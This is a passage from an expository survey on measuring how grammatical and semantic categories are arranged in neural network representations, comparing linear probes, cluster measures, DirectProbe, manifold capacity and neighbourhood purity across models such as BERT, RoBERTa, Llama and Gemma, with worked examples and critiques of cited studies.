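The data were 800 sentences of fiction, 200 for each construction. At layer 1, linear probes scored near the chance level of 25%. From layer 2 through layer 12 they scored above 90%, whether they used the vector of the subject, verb, object, determiner or the special token BERT places before each sentence.

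Liu and Wu computed the GDV on the special token's vectors, which are often used to represent a whole sentence. The GDV was strongest at layer 4, at about −0.072, and then weakened slightly. If they used the standard scaling, the average distance between constructions at layer 4 was larger than the average distance within them by only about a tenth of a typical distance. So BERT's best separation was about half as strong, by this measure, as that of the overlapping clusters above, even though a linear probe at the same layer was more than 90% accurate.

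The two measures also change differently across layers. Probe accuracy jumps at layer 2 and then stays high, so it doesn't single out layer 4. Liu and Wu describe layer 4 as the point of optimal linear separability, but average distances don't measure linear separability. Liu and Wu also report distinct clusters in two-dimensional maps of the middle layers, where the resultative and caused-motion constructions are close together. They attribute this closeness to the fact that both constructions involve causation. If they are right, the space is organised by relatedness. But the GDV is weak, which is a reason to be cautious about how much of the 768-dimensional arrangement these maps show.

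The probe scores have a simpler explanation for at least one construction. Every *way* sentence has the word *way* as its object, so a probe on the object's vector can identify the construction from that word alone. The repeated word can also make the sentences' vectors cluster without any abstract pattern, which limits what the GDV can show.

### Clusters that form and break up

In image networks, a category can remain easy to decode after the clusters that matched it have disappeared. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) compared linear probes with clusters in ResNet152, a network trained to classify photographs. He used 90,000 images from 300 classes, which also divide into animals and objects. He found clusters by locating dense regions without using the labels, then scored them with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The ARI measures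 agreement between two groupings of the same items, and is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

Probe accuracy for animals versus objects rose steadily and levelled off around layer 124. The clusters' agreement with the same division reached 0.22 by layer 142, then fell to 0 over the final layers, while their agreement with the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55. The network had first formed two large clusters, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects, which then broke into many small ones. Probe accuracy could not have revealed this change, because it stayed level throughout.

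The network could have kept animals and objects apart and still had an ARI of 0, because hundreds of small clusters agree poorly with a division into two, even if every cluster is pure. When Doimo joined the final clusters step by step, starting with those separated by the shallowest dips in density, mammals came together on one branch and other animals on another, with further branches for groups such as birds and dogs. Animals and objects no longer formed two compact clusters, but the distances between the smaller clusters still followed biological relatedness.

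Images can also have many neighbours of their own class without forming clusters that match the classes. In Image GPT, a transformer trained to generate images without class labels, the clusters had an ARI of essentially 0 with the 300 classes at every layer. Yet around layer 20, an average of 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its class, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance for 300 equally common classes.

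### Distance between centroids

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) report a case in which probe accuracy falls while a geometric measure rises. They compared 20 conventional sentences, such as *the dog is outside*, with 20 idiomatic ones, such as *bite the bullet*, in two models of about a billion parameters. For each sentence, they averaged the token vectors at each layer. They kept the 15 vector entries that contributed most to the main directions of variance at that layer. They trained a linear probe on these entries and measured the Euclidean distance between the centroids of the two groups.

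In Llama-3.2-1B, probe accuracy and centroid distance roughly agreed. Accuracy reached 97.5% from layer 12 onwards, and the distance was largest at the last layer, 16. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at the input, at 85%, and declined unevenly towards chance, while the centroid distance grew with depth, peaked at layer 25 and dropped sharply at the output layer. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that the category may remain in Gemma's later layers in a form that a linear probe cannot decode, perhaps because of high variance.

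The distance between the centroids cannot support that reading alone, because it is not divided by the spread within the groups. If a layer multiplies every vector by ten, the centroids move ten times as far apart, but the groups overlap as much as before. A change of scale across Gemma's layers could therefore produce both the rise in distance and the final drop.

Small samples add a second problem. Even if both groups came from the same distribution, their centroids would differ by accident. With 20 sentences in each group, the expected squared distance between the centroids would be

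total variance × (1/20 + 1/20) = one tenth of the total variance

A layer with more variance would show a larger centroid distance even if idiomatic and conventional sentences did not differ. Choosing high-variance entries makes this more of a concern.

With only 40 sentences, the accuracies are also uncertain. Gemma's 85% is 34 correct answers, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 94%. Random guessing would get at least 26 of 40 (65%) right about 4% of the time. Over Gemma's 27 sets of vectors, one such score would be unsurprising, so the partial recoveries in its middle layers may be noise.

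Gemma's best score came from the input layer, where attention has not yet combined any words, so the probe must have used differences in vocabulary rather than the idioms' meanings, which belong to whole phrases. The study is good evidence that centroid distance and probe accuracy can move in opposite directions, but it gives little information about how either model represents idioms.

Even if the measures had agreed, that would not have shown that the category organised the space. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning tasks with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. The three groups had separation ratios above 1, and their convex hulls barely overlapped. Differences in task format explained the separation entirely, so the space was organised by format, which happened to coincide with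 the reasoning labels.

### Generalisation across conditions

Neuroscientists have developed two measures that are stricter than decodability but don't require compact clusters. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call the first "cross-condition generalisation performance" in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. To measure it, an experimenter trains a linear classifier under some conditions and tests it under others. For example, one could train a classifier to separate nouns from verbs using singular forms, then test it on plural ones. An ordinary probe would be trained on both, so it could learn a separate rule for each. A classifier trained only on singular forms succeeds on plurals only if the boundary between nouns and verbs runs roughly the same way in both.

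Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas of two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. Sometimes the rules for all four images changed at once without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden context. Context, action and reward defined eight conditions. For each condition, the neurons' individual average activities gave a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, much like a contextual vector.

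Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Linear classifiers could decode nearly all of these splits, including arbitrary ones, but far fewer generalised to conditions outside the training set. Decoding accuracy alone would also have missed a difference in how two brain areas represented the context. A classifier decoded the context with about 90% accuracy from both the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, and the anterior cingulate cortex, just before its neurons responded to the image. On conditions outside the training set, accuracy was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and about 80% in the anterior cingulate cortex.

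The same contrast appeared in an artificial network that Bernardi and colleagues trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. Linear classifiers could decode all 35 equal splits of the digits almost perfectly from the network's last hidden layer. Only the classifiers for the two splits that the network had learned to report generalised above chance.

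The second measure, the parallelism score, needs no classifier. It pairs each condition in one category with a condition in the other and takes the direction from one to the other. If a_i and b_i are the average vectors of the i-th pair,

v_i = (a_i − b_i) / |a_i − b_i|

parallelism score = the average of v_i · v_j over all pairs of directions, for the pairing that makes it largest

Each product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. With four conditions in each category, there are six cosines and 24 possible pairings. Parallel directions have a cosine of 1, and directions between random points in a high-dimensional space have a cosine close to 0. Similarly, the analogy test for static word vectors works when the step from *man* to *king* is nearly parallel to the step from *woman* to *queen*.

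A high parallelism score usually predicts generalisation, but Bernardi and colleagues give reasons why it may not. The score does not measure the spread around each average, which can tilt the boundary a classifier learns. The test conditions may also lie much closer together than the training conditions, so that a boundary with the right orientation still falls in the wrong place.

Neither measure requires clusters. In the example with 99 noise axes, one could split the words by the sign of their value on one noise axis. A classifier that had learned the clean axis from one half would classify the other half perfectly, and the directions from verbs to nouns would be parallel, even though the distances hardly reflect the category. In the monkeys' brains, too, a classifier for context generalised in all three areas before the image appeared, but a test for clustering alone would have detected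 context only in the hippocampus.

The square with opposite corners in the same category gives the reverse result. A classifier trained on its left edge learns that nouns are below verbs, but on the right edge nouns are above verbs, so it gets every word there wrong and the parallelism score is −1. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports a milder reversal in human neurons. A classifier trained to tell left from right for a person's own position on a screen scored 0.73 for the position of the prey that the person was chasing. For the other prey it scored 0.32, reliably below the chance level of 0.5, which means that the left-right order was still present but inverted.

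Several findings connect generalisation to learning or behaviour. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) studied two monkeys that performed a task equally well. While the cue was visible, a decoder could identify the task's rule in both animals but generalised in only one. The animals' reaction times also followed different patterns. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* found that decoding of an object's shape did not change as monkeys learned, but the shape classifier generalised better to a second set of stimuli.

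Bernardi and colleagues make a similar but less secure argument from the monkeys' errors. When the monkeys made mistakes, generalisation for context fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the two frontal areas, all statistically significant drops. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas. These drops were not significant, but in the frontal areas they were almost as large as the drops in generalisation, and their uncertainty was about three times as large. The data therefore do not establish that errors leave decoding intact.

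Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models. Their text version of the task used four nonsense words. The correct answer to each was "left" or "right", and all the correct answers reversed at unannounced points. In some sessions a model corrected its answers to the other words after a single error, which suggests it had inferred the change of context. In those sessions its vectors showed more of the geometry that supports generalisation, mainly in the middle and higher layers, while the lower layers already encoded the word's identity.

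Zeng and Wang also found that fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and cross-condition generalisation by about 13%. Conversely, training the higher layers directly towards the desired geometry made sessions with successful inference 2.7 times as common. The second result is stronger evidence that the geometry matters to the model's behaviour, although such training may change more than the geometry. However, the categories in these experiments are contexts, answers and outcomes. A part of speech would be a harder test because it would have to generalise across thousands of words and many kinds of sentence, whereas the task had only eight conditions.

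## Measuring separability without choosing a classifier

Cross-condition generalisation, like ordinary probing, depends on a trained classifier, and the result of training depends partly on chance. Zhou and Srikumar trained 21 kinds of probe to predict the semantic role of prepositions, ten times each, with different random starting weights. On vectors from BERT-large, the accuracy of one small neural network ranged from 64.33% to 72.21%, a difference of 36 of the 457 test prepositions. The accuracy of the only linear probe varied much less, by at most 0.66 points, or three prepositions, on any of the five models they studied.

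This suggests using only linear probes. Zhou and Srikumar object that a linear probe may misjudge vectors whose categories need a curved boundary. They proposed DirectProbe, a method meant to describe every classifier that fits the data. The set of all such classifiers is the version space, a term from Tom Mitchell's work on machine learning in 1982. If a few errors are allowed, it is

V_ε(H, E, D) = the set of all h in H for which err(h, E, D) ≤ ε

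Here H is the set of classifiers considered, E is the model that produces the vectors, D is the annotated training set, and err is the share of D that a classifier gets wrong. When ε = 0, the version space contains only the classifiers that fit D perfectly. Nobody can list them all, so DirectProbe approximates the version space by finding the gaps where their decision boundaries can lie.

### Merging seven words by hand

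DirectProbe starts with each word in its own cluster. It takes the two closest clusters of the same category, measured between centroids, and merges them if the convex hull of the result doesn't overlap any cluster of another category. Otherwise, it moves on to the next closest pair. It stops when no merge is possible.

Suppose four nouns lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 0), and three verbs lie at (3, 1), (3, 4) and (3, −3).

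| Step | Closest pair of the same category | Distance between centroids | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nouns (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | merge |
| 2 | nouns (6, 0) and (8, 0) | 2 | merge |
| 3 | verbs (3, 1) and (3, 4) | 3 | merge |
| 4 | the two merged verbs and (3, −3) | 5.5 | merge |
| 5 | the left and right pairs of nouns | 6.5 | no merge |

The merge in step 5 fails because the hull of the four nouns is the line segment from (0, 0) to (8, 0), which crosses the verbs' hull at (3, 0). The verbs end up in one cluster and the nouns in two.

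In 768 dimensions nobody can see whether two hulls cross, so DirectProbe uses a linear programme, a standard method that can decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Disjoint hulls are linearly separable, so the programme looks for a vector w and a number b such that

w·x + b ≥ 1 for every x in one cluster

w·x + b ≤ −1 for every x in the other

For the verbs and the left pair of nouns, w = (1, 0) and b = −2 is a solution. Step 5 has no solution. The point (3, 0) is halfway between the nouns (0, 0) and (6, 0), so w·x + b would have to be at most −1 there. It is also on the line segment between the verbs (3, 1) and (3, −3), so w·x + b would have to be at least 1.

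DirectProbe then measures the shortest distance between the hulls of finished clusters. It uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The SVM finds the shortest w that satisfies the inequalities above, and the distance between the hulls is 2/|w|. In the example, the boundary between the left-hand nouns and the verbs is the vertical line through 2, and their hulls are 2 apart. The verbs' hull is 3 away from the hull of the right-hand pair of nouns.

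Without the verb at (3, −3), all four nouns would merge, leaving one cluster per category. The two clusters would be only 1 apart, because the nouns' hull would pass directly below the verb at (3, 1). A single stray word can therefore raise both the number of clusters and the smallest distance between them. Smallest distances are comparable only when the categories are divided into clusters in the same way.

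### One cluster per category

Zhou and Srikumar applied DirectProbe to five models from 2018 and 2019: ELMo, two sizes of BERT, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a revised training procedure. The five sets of categories were parts of speech, dependency relations, the two kinds of preposition supersense, and semantic relations between pairs of nouns. DirectProbe returned one cluster per category in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and category set. BERT-base, for example, had 17 clusters for 17 part-of-speech tags. The exception was RoBERTa-large, which had 1,487 clusters for the same tags.

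One cluster per category means only that every two categories are linearly separable. If the hulls of two whole categories are disjoint, so are the hulls of any of their parts, so DirectProbe never rejects a merge. The distances between centroids determine only the order of the merges, which doesn't affect the result in this case. One cluster per category is therefore not evidence that the categories are compact. The nouns and verbs with one clean axis and 99 noisy ones would form two clusters even though their neighbourhoods are mixed.

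For some tasks, random categories would probably give the same result. The 4,282 training prepositions average 93 per role, so two typical roles together have about 186 points. By Cover's count, any division of so few points would normally be separable in 768 dimensions. Typical pairs of semantic relations or dependency relations also have too few points to make separability surprising in their 1,536 dimensions. Parts of speech are a better test because two typical tags together have almost 2,000 words, well above Cover's halfway number.

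A follow-up study shows how little a perfect result can mean. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, compared five sizes of BERT. In the smallest, with only 128 dimensions, each of the 46 preposition roles had a cluster of its own, yet the best probe was right only 58.38% of the time. For parts of speech, the last layers of the five models gave these results:

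| Model | Layers | Dimensions | Clusters for 17 tags | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | 3,936 | 90.76% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 2,429 | 93.81% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 17 | 94.26% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 17 | 94.40% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 17 | 93.39% |

BERT-mini and BERT-small have the same number of layers, but BERT-small has twice as many dimensions and only 17 clusters, compared with 2,429 for BERT-mini. Their accuracies differ by less than half a point. BERT-mini is also slightly more accurate than BERT-base, which suggests that a space with a very large number of clusters is not necessarily badly arranged.

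RoBERTa-large's 1,487 clusters may come from a few stray words. A linear SVM got only about five of the 16,860 training words wrong, an accuracy of 99.97%. A stray word blocks every merge whose hull would contain it, and the clusters that remain can block one another. DirectProbe may also end with more clusters than necessary because it always tries to merge the closest pair first. Users can discard very small clusters as noise, but Zhou and Srikumar kept them all. They concluded that the best classifier for RoBERTa-large is not linear. That is true of their experiment, but the best part-of-speech probe was a neural network for all five models, including the four with 17 clusters.

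### Distances between the clusters

The distance between hulls can differ between spaces that all have one cluster per category. Zhou and Srikumar measured the smallest distance between any two categories in BERT-base's last layer, before and after fine-tuning on each task:

| Task | Smallest distance before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59% | 95.95% |
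| Dependency relation | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52% | 94.82% |
| Semantic relation | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85% | 90.03% |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13% | 88.40% |
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51% | 81.62% |

The accuracies are meant to be those of the best probe. But for parts of speech before fine-tuning, the paper's detailed results give 94.11% for the best probe and 93.59% for a different method, so the gain may be 1.8 points rather than 2.4. Distance and accuracy both rose on every task, but not in proportion. The smallest distance grew more than elevenfold for semantic relations and about threefold for dependency relations, while accuracy rose by a little over three points in both cases. Distance and accuracy also changed similarly across BERT-base's 12 layers, rising at first and then falling.

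The smallest distance depends on a single pair of categories, so it can fall even while most categories move apart. The follow-up study criticises the earlier one on these grounds and instead tracks each category's distance to its nearest neighbouring category. In BERT-base, fine-tuning increased all of these distances.

In the same study, Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on one task and measured the effect on another. They kept the 40 preposition functions as the categories throughout:

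| Fine-tuned on | Categories farther from their nearest neighbour | Categories closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | | | | 87.75% |
| preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same tag, so fine-tuning on it should draw them together, and it did. The functions remained linearly separable in all four versions of the model. Ranking the versions by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, while the number of clusters would have been 40 for each. This is the best evidence that the distances provide information beyond separability, although it comes from four versions of one model. The gain in accuracy from fine-tuning on roles amounts to fewer than four of the 457 test prepositions.

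Neither study divides these distances by the spread within the categories, so they would grow even if fine-tuning only made the vectors longer, as distances between centroids would. The follow-up study found that clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so a change of scale can't be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning also left much of the earlier arrangement in place. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between every pair of categories before and after fine-tuning (136 distances for 17 tags) and correlated the two lists. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, where the clusters moved most. A similar comparison between training and test words showed that fine-tuning made the two sets less alike. For preposition functions in BERT-small, their correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44. This was also the only case in which accuracy fell, from 86.26%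 to 85.08%, but that is a difference of only about five prepositions.

In programming code, the distances between clusters can nearly vanish. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) used DirectProbe on pairs of code tokens, with the distance between the two tokens in the code's syntax tree as the category. Six layers from three models each gave 9 to 11 clusters for five categories, and the smallest distance between clusters was 0.0 in every case. In the fifth layer of CodeBERT, one of the three models, accuracy fell from 87% for tokens two steps apart to 62% for tokens six steps apart.

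### Errors and the nearest cluster

If a narrow gap makes two categories harder to tell apart, a probe should confuse neighbouring categories more often than distant ones. To check, Zhou and Srikumar sorted all pairs of categories into three groups by distance and counted the best probe's errors in each. For parts of speech, 99.19% of the errors were between tags in the closest group. But that group held 102 of the 136 pairs, so most of the errors would probably have been there even if distance had no effect. The result is clearer for preposition functions, where the closest group held 42% of the pairs and 96.88% of the errors.

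Frequency may explain part of this pattern. Adding words to a category can enlarge its hull but never shrink it, so a frequent category tends to lie closer to others. It also has more test words that could be misclassified. Zhou and Srikumar did not separate the effect of frequency from the effect of how the model arranges the categories.

The clusters can also be used to classify test words, by assigning each word to the cluster with the nearest hull. For BERT-base, this method was 93.59% accurate on parts of speech, close to the best probe's 94.11%. It trailed the best probe by more on dependency relations (87.49% against 91.52%) and semantic relations (80.27% against 86.43%). In every comparison it beat one-nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a test word the category of the closest training word.

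The advantage arises partly because a hull includes the empty space between its words. In the hand example, the hull of the right pair of nouns includes the point (7, 0), where there is no noun. A new noun may lie in or near the region between known nouns without being close to any of them. The result is some evidence that regions between words follow linguistic categories better than the closest neighbours do. A long, thin hull can produce the same result, so it is not evidence of compactness.

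### Whether DirectProbe avoids classifiers

DirectProbe uses classifiers, although Zhou and Srikumar present it as a way to study representations without them. Each solution of the linear programme defines a flat boundary with one cluster on each side, which is a linear classifier that makes no training errors. Every distance between hulls comes from an SVM. The merging also uses the annotators' categories from the start, so it can't show whether the words would form the same groups without those categories. Zhou and Srikumar themselves call DirectProbe a supervised probe in the follow-up study.

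The best defence of DirectProbe is that it characterises all the classifiers that fit the data, while an ordinary probe is only one of them. The gap between two hulls depends only on the points, not on how a probe is trained. A wide gap also leaves room for many boundaries, so training is more likely to find one that works on new words.

This holds for flat boundaries but not for curved ones. In the hand example, a classifier could label a narrow horizontal band through (0, 0) and (8, 0) as nouns and everything else as verbs. The band would pass between the verbs at (3, 1) and (3, −3), so the classifier would label all seven words correctly and belong to the version space. But it would cut through the verbs' hull, which DirectProbe treats as undivided. The clusters therefore describe only classifiers whose boundaries don't cut through any hull. DirectProbe is best understood as a repeatable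 test of linear separability that also measures the gaps.

### Manifold capacity

A yes-or-no test of separability is easy to pass in a space with many dimensions. Manifold capacity, a measure from statistical physics and computational neuroscience, is based on how few dimensions are enough to separate the categories. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) applied it to transformers. In this work, a category's manifold is the set of its members' vectors.

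Suppose there are P categories. One assigns each whole category at random to one of two sides and checks whether a hyperplane can separate the sides, then repeats this with many random assignments. The next step is to reduce the number of dimensions until only half of the assignments are separable. If N dimensions remain,

capacity = P / N

If 33 tags need 330 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1. A higher capacity means that the categories remain separable in fewer dimensions. Mamou and colleagues computed capacity with a formula from statistical physics, and the results closely matched those of this search.

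For single points, Cover's halfway number implies a capacity of about 2. If each category consists of n points with no common structure, the capacity falls to 2/n, because each point constrains the hyperplane separately. Mamou and colleagues took 50 words from each category, so their baseline was 0.04. When they shuffled the labels, the measured capacity was close to that value.

Three geometric quantities determine how far a capacity rises above the baseline. The radius is the size of a category's cloud of points relative to the distance of its centroid from the origin. The dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud extends. Both differ from ordinary measures of spread because they give weight to the points that affect where a separating boundary lies. The third quantity is the average correlation between the centroids of different categories. Capacity is higher when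 all three are small.

Stretching one axis can change capacity, but not a linear probe's best possible accuracy. With one clean axis and 99 noisy ones, a random projection onto a few dimensions mixes the noise with the clean axis, and the categories overlap. If the clean axis is stretched, the categories stay separate after the projection. Multiplying every vector by ten doesn't change capacity, which is an advantage over DirectProbe's distances.

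### Capacity across the layers

Mamou and colleagues measured capacity at each layer of BERT for several kinds of category, including 80 frequent words, 33 part-of-speech tags and a set of named entities such as people and places. In the case of words, a category consists of occurrences of the same word. The trend depended on whether the model could see the word itself:

| Category | Word hidden by a mask | Word visible |
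|---|---|---|
| Words | rises | falls steeply |
| Parts of speech | rises | falls moderately |
| Named entities | rises | changes little |

When a mask hides the word, the starting vector contains nothing specific to it. BERT has to predict the word from its context, and its vectors come to distinguish words, tags and entities as it does so. Radius, dimension and correlation between centroids all fall. When the word is visible, its starting vector already identifies it, so different words are easiest to separate before the first layer. The layers then add context, which spreads out the occurrences of each word. The trends were similar in RoBERTa, two smaller variants of BERT and the first GPT model.

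A tag such as determiner, which covers a few very common words, starts out well separated and loses capacity as those words spread out. Tags that cover many different words, such as noun, change much less. Mamou and colleagues also examined 25 words that can each have three or more tags, such as *back*, *cut* and *close*. For these words, part-of-speech capacity rose across the layers, most strongly in the middle ones, even though the words were visible. This is better evidence of grammatical organisation than the result for all words, because the word alone can't determine the tag.

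The overall fall in capacity seems to conflict with earlier studies, in which probes for parts of speech became more accurate in later layers. Mamou and colleagues reproduced that increase when they trained linear classifiers on 80% of the data, but accuracy fell across the layers when they trained on 10%. They attribute this to different tags of the same word moving apart while the tags as a whole become more entangled. With many examples, a probe can probably learn the distinctions within individual words, but with few it has to rely more on what the words have in common.

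Fine-tuning on parts of speech raised their capacity from 0.0903 after one training step to 0.2361 after 50. For 33 tags, that is a drop from about 365 dimensions to about 140. F1, which combines the precision and completeness of the model's tagging, rose from 0.04 to 0.87 over the same steps. Capacity was already more than twice the baseline after the first step, so the low initial F1 doesn't mean that the vectors lacked the categories. The model had hardly begun to learn how to turn the vectors into tags.

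### Capacity in larger language models

A similar gap between separable vectors and correct answers appears in models that receive their task as a prompt. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had decoder models classify sentences by emotion, topic or intent, with five categories of each. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on emotions ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on the examples chosen, but the capacity of the last token's vectors in the final layer barely changed. Even in the worst runs, capacity was higher than with a plain instruction, although the instruction usually produced better answers than so few examples. The categories were separable, but the model's fixed output layer didn't use that separation well.

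Capacity also depended on the task the model was given. Prompt examples of one task lowered the capacity of the other tasks' categories in the later layers at the last token, and more examples lowered it further. Any claim about how a category organises a decoder's space therefore has to specify the prompt.

Over a longer text, capacity and decodability can diverge within the same layer. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model 256 nested logical expressions to solve step by step. At each point in the solution, they grouped the 256 vectors by whether a particular intermediate result was true or false. With two categories, capacity is 2/N, where N is the average number of dimensions a random projection needs to keep the categories separable. For points with no structure, N is about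 128 by Cover's count, so capacity is about 0.016.

Capacity for an intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote it, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, though less, when a later step required the result. Linear probe accuracy declined much less, staying above 90% while the model worked on the next two steps. Chun and colleagues describe this as the difference between retaining information and having it ready for use.

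Chun and colleagues tested whether the second peak appears only because the model is about to write the earlier result again. They had the model replace that part of its working with asterisks, and the peak remained. The overall pattern also appeared in two other models and in a task about applicants' eligibility written in ordinary prose. Truth values are not linguistic categories, and it is an open question whether the separability of parts of speech rises and falls in the same way as a model writes. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* comes closer to word meaning by studying categories of concepts in Llama-3-8B. It uses a related theory, which connects geometry to how well a classifier learns from a few examples, and finds that the categories' geometry varies from layer to layer.

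## Neighbourhoods and shared categories

Neighbourhood purity is a more local measure than capacity or the distance between hulls. It is the average share of a word occurrence's k nearest neighbours that have the same category, and it needs no boundary and no trained classifier. If s_i of the k nearest neighbours of occurrence i have its category, then for N occurrences

purity = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / (k × N)

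### Chance levels and the choice of k

Suppose a sample contains two nouns and two verbs, each occurring twice, at these positions on a line: *bat* at 0 and 1, *slept* at 4 and 5, *barn* at 11 and 12, and *flew* at 15 and 16.

| k | Purity, all neighbours | Purity without same-word neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| every other occurrence | 0.43 | 0.33 |

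With k = 1, purity is perfect, but only because every occurrence's nearest neighbour is another occurrence of the same word. The nearest different word always has the other category, so purity drops to 0 when same-word neighbours are excluded. In the last row, every other occurrence is a neighbour, so purity depends only on how many words each category has.

Category frequency sets the chance level. If 30% of the tokens in a sample are nouns, random neighbours give a noun a purity of about 0.30. If 5% are adverbs, random neighbours give an adverb a purity of about 0.05. With p as the category's share of the sample, one can rescale its purity so that chance gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1:

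corrected purity = (purity − p) / (1 − p)

A purity of 0.65 for these nouns and 0.525 for these adverbs both come to 0.5. An average over all words can hide the problem. If one of two categories covers 90% of the words, random neighbours give an average purity of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Averaging within each category and then across the two lowers the chance level to 0.5.

A large k also limits how high rare categories can score. With k = 10, a tag that has only six words in the sample cannot score above 0.5, because each of its words has only five possible neighbours with that tag.

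### Neighbours that are the same word

Same-word neighbours are as much of a problem in real models as on the line. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, cut each one off at a noun, and recorded the noun's vector at every layer of Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer decoder. They varied the number of different nouns but kept the total at 10,000, so with 100 nouns, for example, each occurred 100 times. For each occurrence, they took as many nearest neighbours as the noun had other occurrences, 99 in this case, and computed the share that were the same noun.

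In the early and middle layers this share stayed close to 1, however many different nouns the sample contained. It fell in the later layers, most in samples with many different nouns, where it reached about 0.2 to 0.4 by the last layer. Without any grouping by word it would be about 1/n for n nouns, or 0.0002 for 5,000 nouns, so even the lowest values are far above chance. Osman and colleagues don't fully explain the decline. One reason may be that a decoder's last layer represents the upcoming token more than the current one, as Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*.

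These figures determine much of what part-of-speech purity can show. Let s be the share of neighbours that are the same word, t the share of those that also have the same tag, and q the purity among the remaining neighbours. Then

purity = s × t + (1 − s) × q

Most words nearly always have the same tag, so t is close to 1. Suppose t is 0.98 and different words are neighbours at random, so that q = 0.30 for nouns in the sample above. If s is 0.95, as in a middle layer, noun purity is about 0.95. If s is 0.30, as in a late layer, it is about 0.50. A plot of purity against depth would then make it look as if the model groups nouns together in its middle layers and scatters them later, although q is at chance throughout. The value to report is therefore q, computed without same-word neighbours. Even q can be too high if related forms such as *bat* and *bats* lie close together, a word-form effect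 that also distorts clustering.

Neighbourhood purity depends on the sample as much as on the model. If each word occurs five times and k is 10, at least six of an occurrence's neighbours must be other words. If each word occurs 400 times, all ten can be the same word. An ordinary text sample includes both frequent and rare words, with thousands of occurrences of *the* and perhaps one of *pipistrelle*. Determiners can therefore reach nearly perfect purity through repetition alone, but nouns cannot.

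An older study of dependency relations, *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (2020), has the same confound. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour, by cosine distance, of 400,000 content words in ELMo's space. The neighbour had the same dependency relation in 58.0% of cases, but it was the same word in 73.6%. Some words nearly always play the same role in a sentence, so a same-word neighbour can match the relation even if the space is not organised by grammar. To control for this, they repeated the test on the parts of speech whose words appear in the most varied roles. The share of matching relations fell to 50.9%, although slightly more of the neighbours were the same word.

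They also looked for a part of the space where structure matters more than the word. They used BERT to replace the content words of Wikipedia sentences one after another, producing groups of sentences with roughly the same structure but different meanings. They then trained a linear map from ELMo's 2,048 dimensions to 75, drawing together pairs of words in matching positions and pushing apart pairs from differently structured sentences. After this mapping, the nearest neighbour of *projectile* in one sentence changed from another *projectile* to *weapon*, at the end of a similar subject phrase.

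| Vectors | Same word | Same dependency relation | Same relation, words with varied roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 73.6% | 58.0% | 50.9% |
| ELMo after the learned map | 28.4% | 69.9% | 67.1% |

A map trained in the same way on an untrained ELMo gave only 46.1% for the dependency relation, so the map alone does not explain the improvement. Grammatical role organises neighbourhoods more in these 75 dimensions than in the full space, where neighbourhoods depend mostly on word identity.

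### Metaphorical verbs

Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, removed same-word neighbours in a different way, by excluding every example of 30 verbs from the training data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the remaining examples to decide whether a verb is literal or metaphorical (*absorbed* is metaphorical in *the committee absorbed the cost*). They then tested the model on the 30 excluded verbs and on 30 others that it had seen in training. For each test verb, they found the ten nearest training examples by cosine similarity and computed purity. They also used these neighbours to classify the verb, and scored the result by F1 for the metaphorical category. In a "context-only" variant, they replaced the verb with a mask.

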